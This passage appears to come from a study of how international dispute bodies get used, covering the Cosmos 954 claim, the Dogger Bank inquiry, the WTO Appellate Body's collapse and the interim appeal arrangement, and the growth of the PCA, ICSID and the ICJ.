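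Schwartz and Berlin (1982) give the best answer to Haanappel in *After the Fall*. They imagine an army that wanders over a border during an exercise and lays an unknown number of mines. The neighbouring state has to sweep the whole area, and nobody can safely use any of it until the sweep is done. All the land has lost value, even if the sweep turns up only a few mines or none, so the army's government should pay for the whole sweep. The analogy suits northern Canada well, since nobody knew where the dangerous fragments lay. It also fits the treaty's aim of restoring victims to the condition they would have been in without the accident.

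Schwartz and Berlin find the sovereignty argument much weaker. The Soviet delegate had insisted during negotiations that the Convention not provide token damages for a harmless intrusion, and the United States had agreed. Canada's strongest claim was therefore for its clean-up costs, and no tribunal had ruled on a claim like it.

### Why no commission met

Canada presented the claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the first anniversary of the crash. The treaty's limits and the actual course of the dispute compare as follows:

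| Step | Limit in the treaty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Canada presents its claim | 24 January 1979 | 23 January 1979 |
| Canada hands over its last documents | None | 15 March 1979 |
| Either side can demand a commission | From 15 March 1980 | Neither did |
| All members are in place | 15 September 1980, if requested at once | No commission |
| The commission gives its award | 15 September 1981, unless it needs longer | The states settled on 2 April 1981 |

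For most of 1979 the Soviet government offered nothing. Its note of 2 May pointed to other space treaties that require states to return fallen objects. *International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (Christol 1980) reports that a Soviet diplomat told the Canadians in September that a response was coming, but that none had arrived by the end of October. Talks began in February 1980, about a month before Canada could demand a commission, and continued in June and November. Under a protocol the two governments signed in Moscow, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars "in full and final settlement". The protocol does not mention the Convention or include an admission of liability.

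The sum was just under half of the claim and about a fifth of what the operation had cost Canada. In *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris*, Lee and Sproule (1989), both Canadian officials, reject the inference that victims are poorly compensated under the Convention. They attribute the figure to earlier lump-sum settlements, political considerations and "the desirability of prolonging negotiations", though they probably meant the desirability of not prolonging them.

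A commission also offered Canada little. It would have taken until about September 1981 to decide, and the two countries would normally have split the commission's expenses equally. It might have accepted Haanappel's argument, and because the award would have been public, that would have weakened the next victim's claim too. The Soviet Union could also have rejected an award in Canada's favour.

Suppose, using invented odds, that Canada estimated a 70 percent chance of winning the full 6 million dollars and an 80 percent chance that Moscow would then pay. Going to a commission would have been worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 6 = 3.36 million dollars, before expenses and another year of waiting, so accepting 3 million would have been reasonable. If Moscow had been certain to pay, a commission would have been worth 4.2 million and the settlement would have looked poor. In the terms of the earlier inequality,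 Canada could be nearly sure of getting a commission (q was close to 1), but Moscow's right to refuse the award lowered V, the value of having one.

The Soviet Union had its own reasons to avoid a commission. Its embassy had taken two to four months to answer Canada's questions about the reactor, and had answered them only in part. A commission that set its own procedure might have asked more questions about what was probably a military satellite.

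### Whether the deadline helped

An unfavourable view is that the procedure failed the first time a state needed it. Canada waited more than three years after the crash to receive half of a modest claim. The two states never resolved the main legal question, whether the cost of a precautionary search counts as damage, so the next claimant will have to argue it again.

But the option of a commission may have produced the settlement. Farand, writing before the outcome was known, expected Soviet dislike of third-party settlement to speed up a deal. The timing fits this fairly well. The Soviet government put off a substantive reply for most of a year, then started talking a month before the deadline after which either side could take the dispute to a commission.

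The evidence for this is thin, however. The Soviet government may have needed a year to study the accounts. The talks also continued for more than a year after the deadline without either side demanding a commission. If the deadline had worried Moscow, it should have made a serious offer near March 1980. The payment of about half the claim does not prove much either, since negotiators often split the difference when no tribunal is in prospect.

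Records of the talks could settle the question. If Canadian diplomats threatened in February 1980 to ask for a commission, or if Soviet negotiators had instructions to avoid one, the option of a commission mattered. A rise in the Soviet offer as the deadline approached would also suggest that it mattered. If neither side's papers discussed a commission except as a formality, the two governments would probably have reached much the same deal without that option.

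An accident outside the Convention gives some indirect evidence. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died that September. The United States paid Japan two million dollars in January 1955 without admitting liability, although no treaty let Japan demand a commission. Ordinary diplomacy can therefore produce a lump-sum payment with no admission of liability, at least between allies.

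By contrast, no government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, although the fallout reached much of Europe. No treaty obliged the Soviet Union to pay. The comparison suggests that the Liability Convention helped Canada, but it doesn't show which part of the convention helped, because the countries affected by Chernobyl had neither a clear rule of liability nor a commission. The potential bill was also far larger than Canada's, which gave the Soviet Union more reason to refuse.

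### Debris in other countries and in national law

Canada's claim is still the only one a state is known to have presented under the Convention, partly because falling debris has rarely done much harm. Schwartz and Berlin cite a newspaper count of at least 45 cases before July 1979 in which fragments from one country's launches turned up in another. The only known casualty was a cow in Cuba. When the American space station Skylab scattered debris over Australia that month, NASA's general counsel said claimants would need to show only that Skylab had caused the damage. Nobody reported any damage, and Australia made no claim.

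The most expensive accident since then was a collision in orbit in February 2009, when a defunct Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, destroyed a working satellite belonging to the American company Iridium. The United States made no public claim against Russia. It would have had to prove that Russia was at fault, which would have been difficult because Cosmos 2251 could not steer and Iridium's satellite could have moved.

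Kerrest (2001) points out that victims can also go to the launching state's own courts or agencies, but a government may not pursue a claim under the Convention for the same damage at the same time. This route can be of limited use to foreigners. Christol noted in 1980 that the main American statute for suing the government did not cover accidents abroad, and that NASA could settle certain claims itself only up to $25,000.

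The Convention excludes a launching state's own citizens, so they can claim only under national law. In March 2024 a piece of equipment from the International Space Station went through the roof of a house in Florida, and the family filed a claim with NASA for more than 80,000 dollars. If the house had been in Canada, the Canadian government could have claimed on the family's behalf without proving negligence. The commission has no power over national claims like this one, so they don't show that it has been bypassed.

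### The Dogger Bank inquiry

Seven decades before Cosmos 954, Britain and Russia did agree to put a deadly mistake before an international panel. On the night of 21 October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan mistook British trawlers for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them at the Dogger Bank, a fishing ground in the North Sea. They sank one trawler, killed two fishermen and hit two of their own ships. The British navy prepared to intercept the fleet, and for several days war seemed possible.

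Within a week the two governments had agreed in principle to an international inquiry. They used the commissions of inquiry from the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, which Russia had called. Braverman credits the idea to the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens. The commissions depended on consent, and their reports were not binding.

Five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, heard witnesses in Paris and reported in February 1905. The majority found that no torpedo boats were present and that the Russian commander, Zinovy Rozhestvensky, was not justified in opening fire. They added that their findings did not discredit his humanity or his military ability. Russia paid about 65,000 pounds in compensation.

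Both governments badly wanted to avoid war. Russia was already losing one war and could not fight another. Britain was allied to Japan but did not want to fight Russia. France, Russia's ally, had just settled its colonial quarrels with Britain and pressed both sides to compromise. The Tsar had already expressed regret, so an inquiry did not require Russia to abandon a claim of complete innocence. The main question left was whether there had been torpedo boats among the trawlers, a matter of fact that naval officers were well placed to judge. An inquiry could also help Russia by finding that the attack was an honest mistake, which it could not have done if the attack had been deliberate.

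The 1899 treaty recommended inquiries only for disputes that involved neither honour nor vital interests, and the Dogger Bank dispute involved both. The two governments also asked the admirals to assign blame, which went beyond fact-finding. Braverman cites Michael Becker's argument that the older commissions dealt with law as well as facts, and the Dogger Bank case supports it. The governments could expand the procedure because they wrote the mandate themselves, after the accident and with a shared interest in ending the crisis.

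Canada and the Soviet Union were under no such pressure. They agreed on where the debris had come from, nobody had died, and neither feared a war. They were arguing about money, which diplomats could settle in private. In a crisis like Dogger Bank, where the British and Russian governments had their report in about four months, the Convention's commission would come too late unless both sides agreed to waive the timetable. Neither side can demand a commission until at least a year after the accident.

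States used the Hague procedure only a few more times. France and Italy used it in 1912 after Italian warships stopped a French steamer off Tunisia, and Germany and the Netherlands used it to investigate the 1916 sinking of the Dutch liner *Tubantia*. The Dutch case took much longer than Dogger Bank because Germany denied responsibility and the inquiry did not take place until after the First World War. The commission concluded in 1922 that a German torpedo had sunk the ship.

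## The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the main global trade agreements and settles disputes about them. A panel, normally of three experts, hears each complaint first. Until December 2019, either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges, three of whom sat on each case.

Unlike the bodies described so far, the Appellate Body had plenty of work. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) counts 615 complaints from 1995 to the end of 2022, and governments filed 593 of them before 2020, an average of about 24 a year. They appealed about two thirds of the panel reports, well over 100 in all. The Appellate Body stopped working because the United States blocked replacements for judges whose terms had ended.

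### Why governments used it

Every state that joins the WTO accepts its dispute procedure, without a separate declaration or reservations. A government with a complaint must first ask the other side for consultations. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, it can request a panel.

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO took over, an accused government could block both the panel and the adoption of its report, because each needed consensus. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* reversed this in 1995 for most steps. Consensus means that no member present formally objects, so requiring a consensus to *stop* a step makes it almost automatic:

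| Step | What happens by default | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel, at the second request | It goes ahead | All members together |
| Choosing the panel | The WTO's Director-General chooses if the parties cannot agree | Nobody |
| Adopting a panel report | It goes ahead | All members together, or a party that appeals |
| Adopting an Appellate Body report | It goes ahead | All members together |
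| Allowing the winner to retaliate | It goes ahead | All members together |
| Appointing an Appellate Body judge | Nothing happens | Any one member |

Some proposals for AI disputes would copy this *negative voting rule*. It is stricter than the rule for challenge inspections because, at the WTO, the government that won the case would have to join in rejecting the ruling.

The result was also valuable. A losing state normally has up to 15 months to comply, and if it does not, the winner can impose trade barriers equivalent to its loss. In return, members promise not to judge and punish breaches on their own. In the earlier inequality, q (the chance that the trigger works) was close to 1, V (the value of the result) was high, and the rules prohibited unilateral tariffs, the most tempting alternative.

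These features do not fully explain why governments used the system. Governments brought more than 200 complaints under GATT even though the accused government could block them. Trade disputes are frequent, companies press their governments to act, and Guzman's theory predicts that states will accept tribunals more readily in routine commerce than in security. But governments filed several times as many complaints per year after 1995. The WTO had more members and covered more subjects than GATT, but the loss of the veto very probably contributed to the increase.

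### How one government stopped it

The Understanding provides that members appoint the judges for four years, renewable once, and that "vacancies shall be filled as they arise". It sets no special voting rule for appointments, so the general rule of consensus applies and a single member's objection can block an appointment.

Panels do not have this weakness, because the Director-General can fill their seats. The space claims commission and the OSCE Court have similar fallbacks, but the negotiators gave the Appellate Body none.

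In 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge, Seung Wha Chang, because it objected to rulings he had taken part in. The Trump administration then blocked every selection process from starting. Japan's trade ministry, METI, dates the unfilled vacancies from June 2017. An appeal needs three judges, and on 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three ended. The remaining judge left about a year later.

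The Biden and second Trump administrations have both continued the block. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members on 24 November 2026 to start filling the vacancies. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again.

The other members may have had a way around the veto, but they never tried it. The WTO's founding agreement allows a vote when consensus fails, and some trade lawyers urged members to hold one. However, a footnote excludes voting when members meet as the Dispute Settlement Body, which makes the appointments, so they would have had to vote in another council and defend the legality of doing so. Outvoting the United States might also have driven it out of the organization.

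### The American complaints and the replies

The fullest account of the complaints is the *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), by the Office of the United States Trade Representative, which conducts American trade negotiations. Its main charge is that the judges broke the rule that rulings "cannot add to or diminish" what members agreed to. It also objects in principle to Americans living under rules made by "three individuals sitting in Geneva", and notes that the treaty calls them "persons", not judges.

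The simplest American complaint concerns deadlines. An appeal may "in no case" take more than 90 days. The judges generally kept to this until 2011, then routinely overran, sometimes by many months, without consulting the parties. They also let colleagues finish cases after their terms had ended, although only WTO members can appoint a judge. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* records the defence that the Appellate Body lacked resources and that parts of its rules were vague, though the 90-day limit is not. The Dispute Settlement Understanding also obliges the judges to address every issue that a party properly raises, so governments that appealed on many points lengthened their own cases. The American block on appointments made the delays worse after 2017 by leaving fewer judges, but they had been missing the deadline for years before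 that.

Precedent is harder to judge. In 2008, in a case about American duties on Mexican stainless steel, the Appellate Body held that panels should follow its earlier interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. USTR objects that, under the treaty, only the members acting collectively can adopt authoritative interpretations. Defenders can point to the Understanding's aim of "security and predictability", which would be harder to achieve if panels decided identical cases differently. Courts without a formal doctrine of precedent usually follow their own past decisions too, so the practice was unremarkable, though the wording of the 2008 ruling left it open to criticism.

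The largest stakes were in trade remedies, the extra duties that a country imposes on imports that are dumped, subsidized or arriving in a sudden surge. Goods are dumped when a firm sells them abroad for less than at home. Suppose a foreign firm charges 100 at home and makes two export sales, one at 80 and one at 120. Its average export price is 100, so there is no dumping. The American method, called "zeroing", counts the dumping on the second sale as zero instead of minus 20. The total dumping is then 20 on exports worth 200, so the firm faces a duty of 10 percent.

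The Appellate Body ruled against zeroing in a series of cases. It reasoned that a margin of dumping describes the product as a whole, so an investigator cannot disregard sales that were not dumped. USTR replies that no text prohibits the method and that the agreement on dumping requires adjudicators to accept any permissible reading. The judges added an obligation if states remain free to do whatever a treaty does not prohibit, but they applied an existing one if states must interpret general terms, such as a "fair comparison" of prices, in good faith.

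USTR also objects to rulings on subsidies from state-owned companies, mainly with China in mind. The Appellate Body held that such a company counts as a "public body" only if it has governmental authority. The United States wanted government control to be enough.

USTR adds that the United States has faced 155 complaints, more than a quarter of the total, while no other member has faced 100. It calculates that the WTO has found an American measure unlawful five or six times a year. That figure seems to apply a 90 percent loss rate to all 155 complaints (0.9 × 155 / 25 = 5.6 a year), but many complaints never reach a ruling. If 35 to 40 percent settled before a panel took them up, as Guzman found for the WTO's early years, the figure would be about three and a half a year. Governments also tend to bring cases they expect to win, so most defendants lose. The United States has itself filed more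 complaints than any other member.

A commentator on a trade-law blog replied in *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) that the United States was the chronic rule-breaker and that its real aim was to keep protectionist measures. This may be true of US motives, but it does not show whether the judges overstepped.

Several other governments agreed with some of the criticisms, including those about the deadline and precedent. In late 2019 members drafted a decision restating the limits on the Appellate Body, and the United States rejected it. USTR argues that new text would be futile until members understand why the judges ignored the old text. This argument has some logic, but it sets a condition that no draft could meet.

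### Whether its strength caused its fall

The features that made the Appellate Body useful to complaining states also raised its *sovereignty cost* for states that lost. Under GATT, the United States could have blocked the reports on zeroing and remained content with the system. After 1995 it could not, because a ruling takes effect unless all the members reject it. It also had little hope of reversing a ruling by negotiation, because new trade rules normally need agreement among all the members.

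In testimony to the Senate Finance Committee in 2020, the former Appellate Body judge Jennifer Hillman broadly argued that governments brought their disputes to the WTO because its dispute settlement was strong, but that this strength contributed to an imbalance with its weaker negotiating side. She quoted Robert Lighthizer, then the US trade representative, who complained that members were trying to win through lawsuits what they could never get in negotiations.

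USTR instead blames the judges for exceeding their limits, not the power they held, and notes that the United States insisted on an effective dispute mechanism in the negotiations that created the WTO. On this view, the Appellate Body would have survived with the same powers if its judges had been more cautious. That is possible, since Washington accepted many adverse rulings, but the complaints go back more than 20 years, almost to the first appeals. A body that rules on disputed texts for decades is bound to disappoint its most frequent defendant eventually.

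Another objection is that other members have also lost important cases without wanting to close the Appellate Body. The European Union and China, for example, both support filling the vacancies. The United States probably differed because it had better alternatives. Most exporters need access to its market, and Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets it impose tariffs on countries whose practices it considers unfair. A smaller economy would lose more from a return to bargaining by pressure.

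The appointment rule also worked for two decades, so it was not enough by itself to stop the Appellate Body. Without the rule, the United States would have had to ignore rulings openly, leave the WTO or bargain for changes, all of which would have been harder than withholding its agreement at a monthly meeting. However, some governments might never have accepted automatic rulings without a say in who made them, so the veto may have been necessary to get their agreement.

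### Appeals that nobody can hear

Besides removing the second stage, the shutdown gave losing governments much the same veto they had under GATT. The Understanding does not allow members to adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a body without judges stays pending indefinitely. Lawyers call this appealing "into the void".

For example, in November 2019 the EU complained about Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore, which is used to make stainless steel and batteries, and about a requirement to process the ore inside the country. The case then went as follows:

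1. Members set up a panel in February 2021.
2. On 30 November 2022 the WTO published the panel's report, which found that both measures broke the rules.
3. Without an appeal, members would have adopted the report within 60 days, and Indonesia would have had to comply within a reasonable period.
4. On 8 December 2022 Indonesia appealed.

With no adopted ruling, that period never began, and the EU could not ask the WTO for permission to retaliate. The EU had already changed its law in 2021 to allow countermeasures in this situation, and in 2023 it consulted businesses about using them against Indonesia. Blocking the Appellate Body therefore removed a binding international procedure and pushed the EU, which had defended that procedure, towards acting alone.

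The United States has used the same route. It appealed a panel report against its tariffs on Chinese goods while it was still refusing to fill the vacancies (Stewart, 2020, *WTO Dispute Settlement Body Meeting of October 26, 2020*). At the end of 2022, 25 disputes had appeals pending. In January 2023 the United States appealed in five more, four of them about its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

Not every losing party takes this step. Both sides can still learn from a panel report how the law probably stands, and they may prefer to settle on that basis. China and Turkey have repeatedly asked members to postpone considering a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles while they negotiate. The latest extension runs to 17 December 2026.

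### The interim appeal arrangement

On 30 April 2020, nineteen WTO members, including the EU, China, Brazil and Canada, announced a substitute for the Appellate Body, the *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020). Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU) already let two governments agree to arbitrate a dispute and be bound by the award. Participants in the arrangement agree in advance to use this procedure for appeals in disputes with one another, so none of them can block a ruling in those disputes by appealing to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case.

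Participants choose a standing pool of ten arbitrators, and three are drawn at random for each appeal. Several rules respond to American complaints. The arbitrators should decide within 90 days and address only the issues needed to resolve the dispute, and they can set page limits. They don't depend on consensus among all WTO members.

By September 2026 the arrangement had 62 members, which accounted for 60.4 percent of world trade (*EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The 62 include the EU and each of its 27 member states. With the EU counted once, as in the 2020 list, membership has grown from 19 to 35.

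The arrangement has had few cases. Its first award came in December 2022, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries. The award was 39 pages long without annexes, and the arbitrators met the 90-day limit. Another award came in July 2025, in a case the EU had brought against China over patent lawsuits. The EU and Turkey also arbitrated an appeal about medicines in 2022, under a separate agreement.

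The small number of appeals may partly reflect success. If an appeal will certainly be heard, a losing state cannot use it to stall, so it has less reason to appeal. The number also reflects how few complaints participants now bring against each other, and the record is too short to tell how much each explanation contributes.

The arrangement's main limit is that it binds only those who join, and the United States has not joined. In November 2026 Brazil, a founding member, asked for a panel on additional American duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent, which followed two Section 301 investigations. The United States objected, which a defendant can do once. Brazil can get its panel by asking again at a later meeting, but if it wins, the United States can still appeal to the empty Appellate Body.

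### Fewer complaints

| Period | New complaints | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2019 | 593 | 24 |
| 2020–2022 | 22 | 7 |
| 2023–2025 | 29 | 10 |

The shutdown does not explain all of this large fall. The number of complaints had varied widely before the shutdown, from 50 in 1997 to 8 in 2011, and disputes over new tariffs pushed it up to 39 in 2018. The pandemic also occupied governments in 2020 and 2021. Complaints rose from 10 in 2024 to 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says*. That was still only about half the earlier average, even though the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners that year.

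The inequality shows why a government might hold back. With the earlier starting values, a ruling is worth 20, the cost of asking is 5 and the alternative is worth 10. If a losing defendant has a 70 percent chance of appealing into the void, and the complainant values an unadopted report at 6 for its effect on public opinion and bargaining, the expected value of the result falls to 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 6 = 10.2. Subtracting the cost of asking leaves 5.2, which is less than the alternative. Against a participant in the interim arrangement, the value stays at 20 and a complaint is still worthwhile. Brazil's request for a panel suggests that some governments value a public finding more than this, or see few alternatives.

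### Reform talks at the end of 2026

In June 2022 ministers set 2024 as the deadline for a fully working dispute system. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, led informal talks that produced a consolidated draft in February 2024. A week later, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), he was reported to have lost his post, and his talks ended. Usha Dwarka-Canabady of Mauritius took over in May, but members missed the deadline. Their positions had partly converged on improving developing countries' access to the system, but on no other issue. A ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 also made no substantive progress on reform.

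In September 2026 members agreed to review the system's history before negotiating again. They have since held information sessions, including one in October that covered making panel reports final. This option would end appeals into the void, and because the Director-General can appoint panellists, no single member could disable the system by blocking appointments. It would also remove the check on panels that negotiators wanted in 1995 when they gave up the right to block reports, and it needs the agreement of governments that now benefit from appealing into the void.

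The United States told the November meeting that it could not accept a fully operating Appellate Body while reform talks continue. It said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 in which the judges departed from the agreements. Colombia's group answered that the talks do not suspend the duty to fill vacancies. The wider reform talks exclude dispute settlement and are aimed at the next ministerial conference in 2028. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) describes them as "treading water" until politics allows real movement.

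## Two bodies that came into use late: the Permanent Court of Arbitration and ICSID

States founded the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) in The Hague in 1899. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank institution in Washington, dates from 1966. Both help parties arbitrate disputes, but neither has judges of its own. Each keeps a list of possible arbitrators and does the office work, such as handling documents and organising hearings, for panels that the parties set up case by case.

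Unlike the Appellate Body, which went from a full docket to none, the Permanent Court of Arbitration and ICSID had few cases for decades and now have hundreds. This happened without their members amending the founding treaties.

### Twenty-five arbitrations in seventy years

Delegates to the 1899 Hague Peace Conference considered a plan to oblige states to arbitrate most disputes about treaties, on subjects from navigation to health, and all claims for damages against a government. Most states refused. The convention they signed recommends arbitration but does not require it, and provides no means of enforcing an award. Born (2012) points out in *A New Generation of International Adjudication* that the "court" they created was a list of names, a small office and a basic set of rules.

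| Period | Cases | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1920 | 15 | 0.7 |
| 1921–1970 | about 10 | 0.2 |
| 1995–2009 | 86 | 6 |
| 2016–2025 | about 520 | 52 |

The first two rows count arbitrations before PCA panels, nearly all between states, while the last two count every new case the PCA's office handled. Part of the growth therefore comes from the office taking on other kinds of work.

States kept arbitrating during the quiet years, holding nearly 200 arbitrations outside the PCA between 1900 and 1970, about eight times as many as inside it. Governments that agreed to arbitrate could choose their own panel and write their own rules, so the PCA's list of arbitrators and its office added little. From 1922 they could also go to a standing court in The Hague, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

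Between the world wars, states signed hundreds of bilateral treaties promising in advance to arbitrate broad classes of disputes. Many governments never ratified them, and the treaties led to fewer than ten arbitrations between 1920 and 1990. A government that wanted to use a treaty still had to accuse another government openly, and had no way to collect an award if it won.

### How the PCA found work

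The PCA's work grew in two ways, both through agreements that others made. In 1976 a United Nations commission, UNCITRAL, published arbitration rules that companies and governments could write into their contracts and treaties. Under these rules, if one side refuses to name an arbitrator, the other can ask the PCA's Secretary-General to designate someone who will make the appointment, so a defendant can no longer stop a case by doing nothing. The Secretary-General handled 46 requests of this general kind in 2025, according to the PCA's annual report for that year.

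The PCA's members also came to read its mandate as covering disputes that involve companies, state enterprises and international organizations. This step was less contentious than the Fact-Finding Commission's use of good offices, because a state that appears before one of its panels has agreed to arbitration in a contract, a treaty or its own law. Of the 86 cases from 1995 to 2009, 73 were commercial or investment cases. In 2025 the office handled 251 cases, old and new:

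| Type of case in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Contracts with a state, state entity or international organization | 119 |
| Investors against states | 116 |
| States against states | 9 |
| Other | 7 |

Nine cases between states is a small share of the docket but a large number for the PCA, which received about one arbitration every three years in its first seventy years. Most of the recent cases between states come from treaties that create panels without giving them an office. The main example is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, whose members accept binding settlement of many disputes in advance. They can choose between courts and arbitration, and if two states have not chosen the same forum, the case goes to an arbitration panel. The PCA served as the office for the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea and for the Netherlands'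 case against Russia over the seizure of a Greenpeace ship. China and Russia refused to take part, and the panels ruled without them.

By 2025, these clauses covered a wide range of disputes. Azerbaijan was suing Armenia under an energy treaty and a wildlife convention. Rwanda began a case against Britain in November over their asylum agreement. The European Union challenged a British ban on fishing for sandeels, a small North Sea fish, and got a ruling just over five months after the panel was formed. In each case, one party relied on consent the other had given earlier.

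Such consent can remain in effect even when a state changes its mind. In October 2022, at India's request, the World Bank appointed a neutral expert to settle questions about two Indian dams under the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides a river system between India and Pakistan. In 2025 India announced that it was holding the treaty in abeyance and asked the expert to suspend the case. He refused, met Pakistan's representatives in Vienna in November without India, and plans to decide in January 2027, though India may not comply.

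The PCA supplies none of this authority itself. Another competent office could have done the same work, so the clauses explain the PCA's revival better than any improvement in the institution does.

### ICSID's slow start

The ICSID Convention, signed in 1965, lets a foreign investor and the state that hosts the investment take a dispute to arbitration or conciliation. A state that joins does not thereby agree to any case. It has to consent separately in writing, and at first states did so mostly in individual contracts, such as a mining concession. Case counts come from statistics that ICSID (2026) published for the years since its first case in 1972:

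| Period | New cases | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1979 | 9 | 1 |
| 1980–1989 | 17 | 2 |
| 1990–1999 | 43 | 4 |
| 2000–2009 | 236 | 24 |
| 2010–2019 | 440 | 44 |
| 2020–2025 | 340 | 57 |

ICSID's caseload began to rise sharply in 1997. It had registered 38 cases in its first 25 years of receiving them, and it registered 31 in the next three. The total reached 1,118 by 30 June 2026, and the number of cases in progress during the preceding year was a record, according to *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer.

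First, states changed how they consented to arbitration. Germany and Pakistan signed the first bilateral investment treaty in 1959. From the early 1980s these treaties usually included a clause that lets an investor from one country take the other to arbitration. The clause is a standing offer, which an investor can accept by filing a claim, even years later and without having signed anything with the government. A Hong Kong company filed such a claim in 1987 under a treaty between Britain and Sri Lanka, after Sri Lankan forces destroyed its shrimp farm during an operation against rebels. It won $460,000 in 1990.

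There were 385 such treaties at the end of the 1980s, 1,857 at the end of the 1990s and more than 2,600 by 2010. Investors have relied on such a treaty in 58 percent of all ICSID cases and on a contract in 15 percent. Cases rose a few years after treaties did, as one would expect if companies first had to invest and then get into a dispute with a government. Argentina's financial collapse at the start of the 2000s also led to more than 40 claims.

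Coverage alone can't explain the result. Even 2,600 treaties would connect only about 14 percent of the possible pairs of states in the world. The OSCE Court covers a much larger share of the pairs in its region and is still idle.

The second change was in who could file. Earlier, a company that had lost a factory abroad usually had to persuade its own government to take up the claim, and the government would weigh one firm's loss against everything else it wanted from the other country. Under an investment treaty, the company itself decides whether to file. It has to pay lawyers, and filing worsens its relationship with the host government, but that government may already have taken its property. In the earlier inequality, C no longer includes the risk of diplomatic retaliation against the claimant's country, and A is low because the main alternative is often the host state's own courts.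 The arrangement also suits the home government, which has a reason to stay out because the ICSID Convention bars it from pressing a claim diplomatically once the dispute is in arbitration, unless the losing state fails to comply.

The Space Liability Convention has the opposite rule, which left Iridium dependent on Washington after it lost its satellite in 2009.

Courts in every ICSID member state must enforce the monetary part of an ICSID award as if it were a final judgment of their own country's courts. An investor that wins against a government can therefore try to seize that government's commercial property in more than 150 countries, though some state property is immune. After a French-owned timber company won an award against Liberia, a court in New York registered the award as a judgment in 1986, but a court in Washington held that the bank accounts of Liberia's embassy could not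 be seized. Such disputes are rare because most states seem to pay, although the evidence is largely anecdotal.

### Born's argument

Born, an arbitration lawyer, argues that scholars have drawn the wrong lesson from how little international courts have been used. They look at what Born calls first-generation tribunals, such as the PCA in its original form and the International Court of Justice. These depend on consent that states rarely give, and nobody can enforce their rulings. Second-generation tribunals include investment and commercial arbitration panels, the World Trade Organization's panels and special claims tribunals. Born holds that their jurisdiction is in effect compulsory, because a country that wants trade and investment has to accept it, and that winners can enforce their decisions. By Born's rough count, they hear more than a hundred times as many cases a year as first-generation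 tribunals.

Born supports this with a survey of 1,755 treaties registered with the United Nations in four sample years between 1990 and 2005. Of the 367 with a binding dispute procedure, 348 provided for arbitration and three sent disputes to the International Court of Justice, including a treaty on controlling locusts in West Africa. Governments rarely wanted the court to hear their disputes, but they trusted its president to pick arbitrators when the parties could not, and 179 treaties gave the president that role.

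The count of cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because fewer than 200 states can bring a case to the International Court of Justice, while any number of companies can bring one to an investment panel. Trade and investment disputes are also much more frequent than border disputes. "Effectively compulsory" is also too strong, since Brazil had concluded no investment treaties by the time Born wrote, yet it has long attracted large amounts of foreign investment.

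ICSID's history is a better test of whether enforcement leads to use, because its convention has required national courts to enforce awards from the start. For thirty years investors hardly used ICSID, since few states had consented to claims. Enforcement therefore cannot have caused the growth by itself, though it probably made the treaty clauses worth using.

Enforceability does seem to affect which procedure claimants choose. ICSID offers both conciliation and arbitration, under the same convention and with the same staff. By the end of 2025 it had registered 1,070 arbitrations and 15 conciliations. Four out of five conciliations that ended with a report failed to produce an agreement. This comparison cannot separate the value of a binding award from the value of an enforceable one, because ICSID awards are both. But it suggests that others, like the OSCE Court's members, see little use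 in a proposal the other side can refuse.

### The recovery of the International Court of Justice

The hardest case for Born's argument is the International Court of Justice, which recovered after what Fontanelli (2021), in *Once burned, twice shy*, calls a "sleepy decade" between 1974 and 1984. Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, count 62 cases between states from 1946 to 1990, or 1.4 a year. States filed 35 in the 1990s, though ten of those were Yugoslavia's claims against NATO members over the 1999 bombing. They filed another 53 between 2001 and the start of December 2019, including 16 after 2015, or about four a year.

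The Court's caseload has continued to grow. The Court had 26 cases pending in April 2025 and now routinely works on three at once, according to a United Nations budget document. Its caseload was at a record when the UN elected five judges in November 2026, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UN elects five judges to International Court of Justice amid record cases* (2026).

The basic rules of the International Court of Justice did not change during this period. Its judgments are binding, but if the losing state disobeys, the winner can only ask the Security Council for help, which the Council has almost never given. One study that Born cites found good compliance with eight of 13 judgments between 1987 and 2004. Governments still filed more cases, so an interstate court can come back into use without enforceable decisions.

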